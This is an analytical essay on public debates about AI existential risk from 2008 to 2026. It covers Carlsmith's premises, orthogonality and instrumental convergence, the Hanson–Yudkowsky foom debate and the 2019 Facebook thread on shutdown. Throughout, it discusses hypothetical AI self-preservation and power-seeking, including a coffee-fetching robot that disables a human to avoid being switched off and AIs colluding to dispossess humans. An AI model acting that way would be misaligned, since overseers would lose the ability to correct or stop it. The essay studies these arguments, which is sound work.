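# Public debates on AI existential risk, 2008 to 2026, and where the two sides misread each other

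## The claims in dispute and what counts as a misreading

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems will cause human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's control over its own future. The idea dates back at least to 1951, when Alan Turing wrote that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Since 2008, people have argued about it publicly in blogs, Facebook posts, open letters, staged debates and podcasts. The worried side thinks the risk is serious and the sceptical side thinks it is not, but views differ within each side. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, expects AI to reach human level and expects engineers to make it safe. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that human-level AI is anywhere near. Both count as sceptics, but a reply to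 one may not address the other's argument at all.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found that writers on both sides also use "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" risk interchangeably. They would reserve "existential" for extinction, while the philosopher Toby Ord also includes a collapse or dystopia from which humanity never recovers. An AI that ruled over well-fed humans for ever would be an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition, if such a life counts as a dystopia, but not on the narrower one. A disaster that killed millions but left the survivors to rebuild would fit neither definition.

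### The worried argument as a chain

Without its details, the argument for worry has four steps.

1. People can build AI much more capable than themselves, and they have strong reasons to do so.
2. Such a system may pursue an objective that its makers did not intend.
3. For most objectives, holding power and staying switched on are useful, so the system will tend to seek both.
4. People may fail to correct the system before it is able to stop them.

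An objective is the quantity or goal that a system's design or training leads it to pursue. Alignment is the work of making that objective match what the system's makers or users want.

Carlsmith's 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out the chain in more detail. It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, and that take account of what power would do for them when they make plans. Carlsmith's six premises are that (1) by 2070 it will be feasible to build such systems; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive; (4) some of the misaligned ones will seek power on a scale that does over a trillion dollars of damage; (5) this will grow until nearly all of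 humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Each premise's probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so multiplying the probabilities gives the overall risk. A reader who gave all six premises 80 per cent would end at about 26 per cent. A reader who thinks such AI is unlikely by 2070 should give the first premise a lower probability, but lowering the third for the same reason would count that doubt twice. Carlsmith first estimated the risk at about 5 per cent, then raised his estimate to over 10 per cent in May 2022.

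Versions of the chain differ in how much they rely on an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves its own design, gets better at improving it, and soon far exceeds human ability. Swoboda and colleagues include an explosion in their reconstruction, while Carlsmith puts little weight on any sudden jump, so refuting it damages the first argument much more than the second. Some worries do not depend on step two at all. In a set of interviews that the Canadian outlet The Hub recorded in June 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark named two routes to disaster besides an AI with the wrong goal: people using an obedient AI to kill, and a slow economic contest in which firms and armies that keep humans in charge lose to those that do not.

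### Two theses about goals

Step two draws on the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) named in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that a system's level of intelligence places almost no limit on which final goal it could have. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. A superb planner that wants only to count the grains of sand on a beach would be strange, but the idea involves no contradiction. Bostrom allows some small exceptions: a system with very low intelligence might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis could also be true even if morality is not a matter of taste. If there are moral facts that move everyone who fully grasps them, a system could still plan brilliantly without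 being able to grasp them.

The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence (an AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) a particular goal would be easy in practice. So a sceptic who answers that sensible engineers will give AI decent values is not arguing against the thesis, and a worried speaker who moves straight from the thesis to probable disaster has skipped an argument. The thesis does rule out inferring that an AI will be benevolent because it is very intelligent. Mitchell may have drawn that inference in a 2024 newspaper interview, quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, when saying of a superintelligent system, "I don't believe that it wouldn't care about our values". This could mean that the system would care because it is intelligent, which contradicts Bostrom, or because its developers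 would give it those values, which does not.

Step three rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same subgoals useful. Bostrom lists survival, protection of the final goal against change, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. An agent that places no value on its own survival still has a reason to survive while it has work left to do. An often-repeated example is that a robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. Stephen Omohundro, who wrote on the subject earlier, used the word "drive". Bostrom avoids it because it suggests an inner urge, and an agent can pursue a subgoal without one, as most adults do when they file a tax return to avoid trouble.

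How much follows from this is disputed. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims that are often made together. The first is that power would help with many goals. The second, which is stronger, is that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue power. The third is stronger still, and the argument for existential risk needs it: that these agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, because an agent with several goals will not sacrifice all the others to one.

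Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tried to formalise what is right in the idea. Tarsney models an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected value given its goals, which are drawn at random, and asks whether it will more often than not choose the option that leaves it more powerful. On several definitions of power, it will. But in many situations nobody can rank the options by power without knowing what the agent wants, and there the result predicts nothing. It predicts more for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, which is the case that most troubles the worried side. The model also assumes a perfectly consistent maximiser, and Tarsney doubts the usual arguments that advanced AI must be one. Bostrom had already conceded that equally powerful rivals complicate the argument.

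### Where sceptics break the chain

The most common objection to step one is about when it will happen. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, and 42 per cent agreed that AI better at research than the best human scientists is too far away to be worth worrying about. Such opinions become outdated quickly. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to extract the arguments about AI from episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast up to March 2026, and a leading sceptical argument was that no credible near-term path to superintelligence exists. Strictly, this objection postpones the chain of steps without refuting it, and whether the delay is a reason for calm depends on how long the precautions would take.

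LeCun objects to step two. He told The Hub that making AI safe is "just another engineering problem", like making turbojets safe, which nobody could have done in 1930 either. He argues that AI will arrive gradually, that its builders will test it as they go, and that they will not build it if they cannot make it safe. He adds that the human wish to dominate comes from our evolution as a social species, and that machines need not have it. This is a fair point about urges, but it does not address instrumental convergence, because an AI could have a reason to keep power without any wish to dominate.

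Another objection concerns step four and holds that other AI will contain dangerous AI. In the same interview, LeCun argued that good people outnumber bad ones, have more money and will have more powerful AI. He was responding to a question about human criminals, and his argument can answer that question on its own. Applying it to an AI that has escaped its makers' control also requires assuming that the defenders' own systems do what the defenders want.

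Mitchell disputes the reasons for believing the story at all. Mitchell told The Hub that current systems have no desires and that complex societies have layers of institutions that protect them from sudden shocks. Mitchell said of the scenario in which people hand over one decision after another to machines, "I just don't see any evidence for that."

### Misreading, rejection and silence

A misreading is a reply that addresses a claim the other side did not make, or treats their claim as stronger, weaker or about something else. It need not be dishonest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* describes the general fault as irrelevant conclusion. For example, a sound proof that Calgary is not Canada's biggest city does not refute the claim that it is the fastest growing. Most misreadings in arguments about AI are of three kinds.

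The best-known misreading is the straw man, in which a speaker attacks a distorted version of an opponent's position. Oswald and Lewiński (2014), in *Pragmatics, cognitive heuristics and the straw man fallacy*, identify two ingredients, the aim of refuting someone and a misrepresentation of what that person holds. The misrepresentation can come from misquotation, selective quotation, words taken out of context or an invented opponent. Exaggeration is the easiest method. In an example from *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), some philosophers propose changing their profession's system of job interviews, and the reply is that "completely abandoning" it would be a mistake. In a hypothetical AI example, Ana says that a capable system with a faulty objective might resist correction, and Ben replies that machines do not hate us, though Ana never mentioned hatred. Ana would also be attacking a straw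 man if Ben said that AI will probably stay under control this century and she replied that only a fool would call disaster impossible.

A scope shift is a misreading that keeps the subject of a claim but changes how likely, how soon or under what conditions the claim is supposed to hold. For example, Ana says AI could escape human control within fifty years, and Ben answers that today's chatbots cannot run a corner shop. Ben may be right about today's chatbots, but Ana's claim was about what could happen over the next fifty years.

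With a changed question, the reply moves from whether the risk exists to what anyone should do about it, or to which problem matters more. Ana says the danger is real, and Ben says that a ban on research would hand the lead to a rival country. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a well-known case that they call the Distraction Argument. Its premises are that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, gives technology executives the loudest voice and turns lawmakers towards the future. Its conclusion is that such talk distracts from the harms AI does today. All of that could be true whether the chance of extinction were one in two or one in a billion. It is a proper argument about priorities, and becomes a misreading only when someone offers it as a reason to think the risk unreal. (Swoboda and colleagues reject much of it; one of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which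 campaigns about the danger.)

Rejecting a claim after understanding it is not a misreading, and Thorstad's paper is an example. It restates Carlsmith's premises in terms close to Carlsmith's own and grants that training can produce goals nobody wanted. One agent that learned to open chests with keys, for example, later collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad denies that such failures will become as severe as Carlsmith's argument requires, partly because language models understand human morality well. When asked to cure cancer as fast as possible, GPT-4o refused to give everyone tumours for research. This is weak evidence, since a system can give the decent answer and still act otherwise, but that is a flaw in Thorstad's argument rather than a misreading of Carlsmith.

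The worried side is sometimes too quick to blame ignorance when people reject its claims. In Field's survey, 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. (Field's abstract gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it, but in the results that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. But the correlation between knowing the term and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers, and only about a tenth of those invited took part. Also, 51 per cent agreed that drives to self-preservation will emerge in advanced AI, so some respondents seem to have had the idea without knowing the term.

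Leaving a claim unanswered is different from misreading it. If Ana gives three reasons and Ben replies accurately to two, he has left a gap but hasn't distorted her argument. Such cases are hard to judge because speakers leave so much out. Koçak and colleagues found that 76 per cent of the conclusions in their podcast corpus depended on at least one unstated premise. A reply to such a premise can look irrelevant, though it may be perceptive.

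### What "poses an existential threat" can mean

The phrase "poses a threat" causes confusion because it can be read in several ways. "The sea poses a threat to the Netherlands", for example, may mean that the chance of a ruinous flood is above zero, which is trivially true. It may mean that the chance would be large if the Dutch stopped maintaining their dykes, which is also true and explains why they spend so much on them. Or it may mean that the chance is large despite the dykes, which most Dutch people would deny. Two engineers who agree on every fact about the dykes could still disagree about whether the sentence is true, because they read it differently.

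"AI poses an existential threat" has the same three meanings. It can mean that the risk is above zero, which few people would deny; even Mitchell told The Hub that nobody can say what AI will be like in 500 years. It can mean that the risk is large unless people act. This fits the view of Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and belongs to the worried side. He told The Hub that research and regulation can make bad outcomes less likely. It can also mean that the risk is large if superintelligence is built, whatever else people do. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy holds this view because he thinks permanent control of superintelligence is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine.

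A speaker who switches between these meanings is equivocating. Such a speaker might argue that no one can rule out an AI catastrophe, so AI poses an existential threat, and that existential threats deserve the world's first attention, so AI does too. "Existential threat" means a risk above zero in the first step and a large risk in the second. Sceptics can make the reverse mistake by moving from "engineers will deal with it" to "there was never any danger". The two positions can be close, as LeCun's turbojet example shows. Turbojets are safe because people put enormous effort into making them safe, and someone worried about AI could say the same about AI. LeCun expects that effort to happen anyway because nobody wants to buy a dangerous machine, while Bengio does not trust it to happen unprompted.

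Percentages are ambiguous in the same way. Carlsmith's 10 per cent is a forecast of what will happen given whatever precautions people actually take. Someone who expects extraordinary precautions could estimate 1 per cent and still believe the danger would be enormous without them.

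## 2008 to 2011: Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky on a local intelligence explosion

One of the first long public arguments about existential risk from AI was between two bloggers who both took powerful AI seriously. Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who had spent nine years as a computer researcher. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on making advanced AI safe. In 2008 they shared a blog, Overcoming Bias, where they had a first exchange in June. On 12 November, Hanson posted a puzzle about an imaginary company, and for the next month the two answered each other in posts and comments. Carl Shulman and James Miller wrote guest posts. The exchange fills most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a book of more than 700 pages that Yudkowsky's institute published.

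On 18 November Hanson listed the points on which he and Yudkowsky agreed: machine intelligence would bring almost unprecedented impact and risk, it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and some people should already be working out how to make it friendly. They disagreed most about the chance that a single AI, programmed by hand, would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put this chance at less than 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky put it at more than 10 per cent.

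A local intelligence explosion, nicknamed "foom", would carry a single AI project past the rest of the world in a short time. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed more about whether the explosion would be local than about its speed. Yudkowsky noted that most critics objected to "fast", while Hanson objected to "local". Hanson himself thought the next great economic change might cut the world economy's doubling time to between a week and a month.

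### Yudkowsky's case: an AI that redesigns itself

The basic idea predated Yudkowsky, and he said so when Hanson seemed to credit him with it. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Yudkowsky tried to explain why this feedback would be stronger than any before it.

Yudkowsky began with optimisation, which he defined as the ability to hit a small target in a large space of possibilities. Rearranging a car's atoms at random would almost never produce something that drives, yet engineers produce such things reliably. Natural selection also produces improbable designs, though slowly and without foresight. Yudkowsky argued that in both cases the optimiser has stayed nearly constant while its products improved. Cats did not make evolution work better, and inventing science left people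 with much the same brains as the first farmers. There are rare exceptions, such as the origin of sex, which changed how selection itself works.

An AI that could rewrite its own code would end this separation. Suppose its makers ask it to find a better way of storing memories, and it then applies the method to its own memory. This makes it slightly better at its next task, which may be another improvement to itself. Yudkowsky called this recursive self-improvement and wanted to keep the term narrow. Farming would not qualify because, although it fed more people and some of them became inventors, farmers never redesigned the human brain.

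Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with bonds. If a bond pays $10 a year and its owner spends the interest, the total paid grows in a straight line, *y* = *mt*. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, the rate of growth depends on how much has already accumulated, so d*y*/d*t* = *my*. The solution is compound interest, *y* = e^(*mt*). In general, he replaced *y* = *f*(*t*) with d*y*/d*t* = *f*(*y*). For something that already grows exponentially, *y* = e^*t*, this gives d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*, whose solution, *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*), goes to infinity at the finite time *C*.

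Yudkowsky imagined chips that double in speed every eighteen months, where the engineers designing them are minds running on those chips. The first doubling takes eighteen months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so the next takes nine months and the one after that four and a half, and infinitely many doublings fit into three years. He wanted to show that progress would follow a different curve if engineers ran on their own chips than if they merely used them. He did not expect the scenario to happen or think that such equations could describe a real AI.

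Self-improvement can also stall. A compiler, which translates programs into machine code, can make itself faster once but gains nothing from repeating the process. Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, revised its own rules of thumb but improved only a little before it stopped. Yudkowsky compared stalling and runaway improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies away if each neutron releases 0.9994 others on average and grows if each releases 1.0006. He thought a self-improving AI would almost certainly either stall or explode, because steady growth at a pace people could follow would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

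Yudkowsky expected an explosion because of how human intelligence evolved. A human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the evolution of our ancestors' brains does not seem to have slowed down as they grew. He argued that if blind selection met no steep diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence, a deliberate designer should be able to go further. He added that neurons fire at most a couple of hundred times a second, while the processors of 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second. An AI that had stopped improving might also seize poorly defended computers across the internet and start improving again. He thought any one of these routes might be enough for an explosion.

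These arguments support a fast intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky needed another to show that it would be local. He pointed out that in 2008 nobody who wrote an AI program bought ready-made knowledge from another AI program. Programs with different designs could not exchange what they had learned, so one AI's improvements to itself would not spread to others. Human brains would be even harder to upgrade. He thought the AI that pulled ahead would probably have bad goals. Its builders would understand it only shallowly, and its values would drift as it changed itself, until it became clever enough to stop the drift. Testing the AI while it was weak would reveal little about how it would behave once it was strong.

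### Hanson's case: growth depends on many people

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that would make tools for making better tools, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge only when its costs were low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success.

The nearest real case Hanson knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Despite this foresight, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that even a look at modern software would have saved the project, because a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually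 come from a big community of builders and users. He asked why, if UberTool is implausible, anyone should believe that a small team's AI could do the same thing.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's inventions did not make Engelbart much faster at inventing the next ones. This is a relevant difference between Engelbart and a self-improving AI, but it leaves open whether the AI's feedback would be strong enough to produce a local intelligence explosion.

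Hanson's second argument came from the history of growth. In his account, steady growth gave way to faster growth only three times in the last few million years, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Between those jumps, many things helped one another grow without causing a new one. Cheaper transport, for example, allows larger markets, which support more specialised makers of transport. Hanson therefore thought that a feedback loop was, by itself, only weak evidence of a coming jump. He compared Yudkowsky's equations to start-ups' "hockey stick" sales forecasts, which stay flat for a while and then rise steeply. Investors have learned to distrust these forecasts, although a few companies do grow that way.

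The benefits also spread more widely with each jump. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every rival, and humans displaced their closest relatives, but latecomers to farming and industry still did well by copying. Hanson attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily, partly because competitors share standards. He expected the same of AI, because companies with customers would settle on common designs and could then buy, sell or copy one another's improvements.

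Hanson distinguished a mind's architecture, its few basic design features, from its content, the many small pieces it accumulates. If AIs improve mostly by gaining content, the whole industry could grow very quickly without any one project leaving the others behind. In a 2010 post, Hanson imagined a genius who discovers a theory of cities, builds a perfect one and conquers the world from it. He wrote that nobody worries about this, because cities work well by getting a great many details right.

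### What each thought they were arguing about

By early December both men were tired of the exchange and tried to identify what they still disagreed about. In "Wrapping Up", Hanson said it was whether an intelligence explosion would be local, which depended on how many powerful architectural insights remained and how quickly anyone could find them. Twenty insights that each doubled an AI's ability would multiply it about a millionfold, which Hanson thought was nowhere near enough. Three days later, in "What Core Argument?", he complained that readers kept asking him to return to the core argument when there was not much of one.

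Yudkowsky diagnosed the disagreement differently in "True Sources of Disagreement", writing that Hanson's models were full of "little black boxes", workers who resembled humans except that they cost less. His own argument was about what happens when someone opens the boxes and changes the design inside. Yudkowsky also suspected that Hanson's demand for well-tested concepts was not the real reason for his doubt. Hanson had recommended a simple growth model from one of his own papers, and Yudkowsky thought it no better tested than the story of the engineers running on their own chips.

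Hanson and Yudkowsky found the stalemate embarrassing because both believed that rational people should not simply agree to disagree, since each should treat the other's opinion as evidence. In "The Mechanics of Disagreement" Yudkowsky gave an example. You have evidence that a tossed coin came up heads, and you put the chance at 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1. You tell someone this, and she answers 25 per cent, or 1 to 3. If she has given your evidence its full weight, her own evidence must favour tails by 12 to 1, and you should accept her answer. If she has cut your odds to 2 to 1 because she does not quite trust you, her own evidence favours tails by only 6 to 1.

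A dispute about the coin then becomes a dispute about how far each person can trust the other's judgement, at which point, Yudkowsky wrote, it "trails off into psychoanalysis and noise". The example fits his debate with Hanson, who gave Yudkowsky's concepts less weight because no research community had tested them, while Yudkowsky discounted the economists' concepts because economists had experience only of humans.

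### Replies that missed

Hanson's demand for tested concepts is the hardest exchange to classify. In "Test Near, Apply Far" he argued that new theories are easy to invent, so in unfamiliar cases people should rely on theories that have already worked in familiar ones. For AI, he meant the economics of growth. But Yudkowsky had argued that those theories assume researchers who think at human speed with human brains, which a self-improving AI would change. Asking him for support from growth economics therefore assumed that it applied to such an AI. Hanson's principle is useful for deciding how confident to be, but it does not show that Yudkowsky was wrong about where growth economics applies.

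Yudkowsky also misread Hanson, treating him as someone who simply extended past growth curves. Hanson had explained that his method was to consider the features that matter for a given purpose. He used the example of a hammer, whose weight matters when you decide whether to carry it, but whose ability to conduct electricity matters in a thunderstorm. He thought growth economists had learned which features matter for growth. When Yudkowsky replied by again contrasting analogy with causal modelling, Hanson asked, "have I completely failed to communicate here?"

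Hanson treated the historical pattern as a rough guide, and in November 2008 he put the chance that it would not continue at between a quarter and a half. Yet in 2012 Yudkowsky wrote that the farming and industrial revolutions were Hanson's "one true analogy", and that Hanson thought the conclusions he drew from them were "absolutely inevitable". This is a scope shift, because it presents a rough guide as a certainty.

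Hanson also pointed out errors in Yudkowsky's complaint about black boxes. Yudkowsky had written that the workers in Hanson's future "aren't even any faster". Hanson replied that he had explicitly discussed communities of faster emulations, which are human minds copied from scanned brains and run on computers. He also corrected Yudkowsky's doubling time for the future economy from six months to between a week and a month. Yudkowsky, who had taken the six-month figure from one of Hanson's papers, changed it. These corrections did not answer Yudkowsky's wider complaint, because speeding up a human mind is not the same as redesigning it.

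Hanson's worst misreading was about whose values the AI would have. In "Two Visions of Heritage" he described Yudkowsky's hope as a team of geniuses who build "a God to rule us all" that loves whatever they tell it to love. Yudkowsky answered in "What I Think, If Not Why", a bare list of his positions. He had argued for years that such an AI should work out what humanity as a whole would want after reflection, and that programmers must not write their own ideals into it. He had published a long document on the idea in 2004.

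Hanson then objected, more persuasively, that many people would not want to live under even that arrangement and would see an attempt to build an AI that takes over the world as an act of war. Yudkowsky replied that someone who divides a pie fairly is not like someone who grabs all of it. That reply answers a charge of selfishness, but Hanson's point was that nobody else had agreed to the division.

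Some complaints of misreading were unfair. In his list of positions, Yudkowsky said that his core argument did not need an explosion within a week and that one lasting two years would be enough. But on 1 December he had defined "fast" as weeks or hours, so Hanson had reported him accurately when he wrote of "a few weeks". The longer period matters in practice because, as Hanson observed, if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secret for two years is difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

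The two also measured the size of the explosion differently. Hanson said that the AI would have to grow by more than twenty powers of ten, or over sixty doublings. He was measuring something like economic output, from less than one person's to more than the whole world's. Yudkowsky thought this far too high and suggested two to six powers of ten, but he was describing how much the AI would need to improve, after some years of work by its makers, before it could build molecular machines. Both figures could be right if a modest gain in thinking brings an enormous gain in power. Hanson doubted that it would, and remarked that taking over the world might need more than "a few mail-order proteins".

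### Where they really disagreed

On other points each man understood the other's claim and rejected it. One was whether a large AI would invent more than many small ones that used the same total computing power. Yudkowsky was sure it would. He argued that four chimpanzees do not make one human, and that a thousand scientists who read papers and talk to each other cannot match a single mind that has read everything and can connect it all directly. Hanson held that innovations come from diverse builders and users, so the more of them the better. He thought humans had surpassed chimpanzees because they could pass on what they learned, and that this did not require a much better brain design.

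Yudkowsky's view implied that the project with the biggest machine would pull away from its rivals, while Hanson's implied that it would gain by trading with them. Neither had conclusive evidence. Chimpanzee brains differ from human brains in organisation as well as size, and Yudkowsky himself thought organisation mattered far more. Hanson relied on the history of human invention, which includes no minds much larger than a human's to compare with large groups of people.

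They also disagreed about how easily anyone could improve on the human mind. Yudkowsky listed its visible flaws, such as the time scientists waste on false leads, and thought that correcting them would speed up the mental part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson replied that he could tell when a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. This was one of his best replies, because he accepted the flaws but argued that a flaw that is easy to see may still be hard to fix.

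A third disagreement, over whether AIs would respect human property, matters more for existential risk than the one over locality. In Hanson's scenario, thousands of AIs would grow rich together. He expected them to leave humans their property, because attacking it would endanger the laws that kept peace among the AIs. Yudkowsky thought that AIs able to inspect one another's code would easily agree to cut the slow and unproductive humans out of the legal system, so humans would be in danger even without a local explosion. Hanson's argument draws on human institutions, which have often protected the weak but have also let strong groups dispossess others while respecting property among themselves.

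### Summaries and restatements

Readers have complained that Hanson and Yudkowsky talked past each other, and Yudkowsky suspected it at the time. When he described the future he thought Hanson considered most likely, he warned that he might be attacking a straw man and added that Hanson had earlier done the same to him. They could correct some misunderstandings in the comments. Early on, for example, Hanson used "unfriendly" for any competitor who came to dominate the others. Yudkowsky objected that he himself used the word to describe an AI's values and behaviour, regardless of its power, and Hanson apologised and reworded the sentence.

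In June 2011 they debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street, where the audience voted, and Hanson then restated his case in writing. He noted that Eurisko was the program whose architecture Yudkowsky most respected. Its author, Lenat, had concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of content, and then built Cyc, a huge store of common-sense facts. Hanson also argued that most recent successes in AI had come from cheaper hardware and from combining many small contributions.

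Kaj Sotala's January 2013 summary is the shortest introduction to the debate. Sotala traced the dispute to Yudkowsky's concept of optimisation power and to Hanson's preference for models that other researchers had already used. He also separated out the further questions of how far an AI could rely on its own resources, how much AIs would share what they knew, and whether the winner would take everything. The summary appears in Hanson and Yudkowsky's book with a warning that it contains many direct quotations without quotation marks, so readers who want either man's exact words will need the original posts.

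Hanson restated his position in February 2013, in reply to the remark about his one true analogy. He wrote that the three past jumps were a "useful, if weak" guide, and he accepted that an AI's ability to redesign itself would be something new. But he argued that dozens of new factors had come and gone over the last few million years, while growth had sped up greatly and lastingly only three times. In his 2014 post "I Still Don't Get Foom", he accepted that machines would eventually beat people at nearly every mental task, but still could not believe that one small project would go from weaker than a single human to ruling the world within weeks. He was still defending his doubts in a 2024 debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira.

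### How the forecasts have fared

Hanson's clearest mistake was about which kind of AI would come first. In 2008 he guessed that it would be emulations of human brains, in about two to six decades, and he accepted the view of most older AI researchers that success by direct programming was many decades away. Nobody has emulated a human brain, but AI systems built in other ways now do much of the programming at the companies that make them. Hanson also had hopes for Cyc, a system built from typed-in facts. Yudkowsky thought such a machine would understand nothing, and the systems that succeeded learned from data instead.

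Yudkowsky did worse on how AI would learn. In December 2008 he listed ways people persuade themselves that they can build AI without understanding intelligence. The first was the belief that they could raise enough money for a supercomputer and run the best available neural network on it, which is roughly what the leading companies later did. He had allowed that such beliefs were "not necessarily false", and his warning that the builders could not predict what they would get has held up better. But he expected deep insights about architecture to matter most, whereas today's language models also needed enormous amounts of human writing. Hanson had said that an AI would have to inherit much of what humans already knew.

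The evidence on sharing also favors Hanson. Developers now routinely download a model that someone else trained and adapt it, which gives them ready-made knowledge. Yudkowsky, however, doubted that anyone could build a program that had human-like skill at a job such as biology research but couldn't learn many other jobs, and the leading models are generalists. In a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, a writer called 1a3orn scored predictions like these and judged that Hanson had done a little better.

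Such a score is little evidence about foom itself, which neither man expected to see so early. Yudkowsky did, however, say which paths would count against him. His theory ruled out an AI that its makers pushed to the level of a very clever human and then slightly beyond human ability, and that kept improving smoothly from there without insight into its own workings and without an explosion. The theory allowed for an AI that reached average human ability through its makers' efforts, without doing much to improve itself, but he thought this less likely. Progress up to the early 2020s looked like this second path, though AI has since begun to take part in its own development.

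The best evidence on how much AI speeds up AI development comes from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio 2026) reports that the company said in May 2026 that Claude had written 80 per cent of the code merged into its software. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they would previously have improved in two. It attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI help with coding, though with substantial uncertainty. On a simple reading, AI added about ten months of progress to the year.

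Salvaggio is sceptical, and points out that Anthropic commissioned the report, blacked out the most useful evidence and was about to sell shares to the public. These are good reasons to want a second estimate, but they do not show that the speed-up is unreal.

If the estimate is roughly right, the loop that Yudkowsky described now exists in partial form, with humans still in it. Work that goes twice as fast for a year could be the start of an explosion, or it could be like the compiler that speeds itself up once and stops. To show that it was the start of an explosion, researchers would have to find that each round of improvement makes the next one larger or easier. Wen's survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), found that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but that studies had not yet established self-improvement that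 reliably accelerates. Leading AI companies say that autonomous improvement is near, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026).

The evidence on locality is mixed. According to Salvaggio, Anthropic said it blacked out parts of METR's report because they might help other companies develop similar techniques. Yudkowsky had expected improvements to stay in one place because different AIs would be unable to use them. Anthropic's worry that its rivals could use them is closer to what Hanson expected, though he also expected such secrets to leak.

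## 2019: the Facebook thread on whether AI would resist being switched off

Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued mainly about how suddenly an AI could become powerful. In 2019 several well-known researchers argued on Facebook about whether a capable AI would have any reason to stop people from switching it off. The thread began on 26 September, when LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, posted a link to *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an article he had just published in Scientific American with Tony Zador, a professor of neuroscience at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Ben Pace copied the comments, fixing some typos, into a post on the forum LessWrong titled *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019).

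### Intelligence without a drive to dominate

LeCun and Zador wrote that people overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive for dominance. The two went together in our history, since intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain rank and have offspring. But intelligence is only a means to an end, and it doesn't create a wish to dominate any more than horns do. AI has not been through natural selection, so it "did not need to evolve a survival instinct".

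LeCun and Zador argued that even in animals, intelligence does not always come with a drive for dominance. They cited female Asian elephants, which live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, and orangutans, which live mostly alone. The males of both species do fight over females, and LeCun and Zador concluded that the pursuit of dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They wrote that a sentient AI would not want to take over the world.

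This argument is a good reply to the films the article mentions, such as *2001*, in which the computer HAL turns on its crew to save itself. It also answers anyone who expects clever machines to be ambitious because clever people sometimes are. LeCun and Zador accept something close to the orthogonality thesis, since they write that intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it". But they do not consider whether one of those goals could give a machine a reason to survive.

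Alex Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, pointed out the gap in a later review of the thread. Evolution produces survival instincts, but it does not follow that nothing else can. (Turner called the mistake affirming the consequent, though its usual name is denying the antecedent.)

The article named no opponent, so the omission was not yet a misreading of anyone in particular. A commenter, Elliot Olds, supplied the missing argument. Olds wrote that people worry about AI seeking power because power and survival help with almost any goal. An AI with the goal of making money on the stock market, for example, would resist shutdown because it earns nothing while it is off. Olds added that LeCun had often written about AI risk but, as far as Olds had seen, had never addressed this point.

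### Russell's coffee robot

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, then offered what he called a toy example. It is a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions that move it between states and collects rewards along the way. The robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off first, but the robot has a button that disables the human. Russell wrote that the robot "will necessarily press that button", although nobody has given it hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

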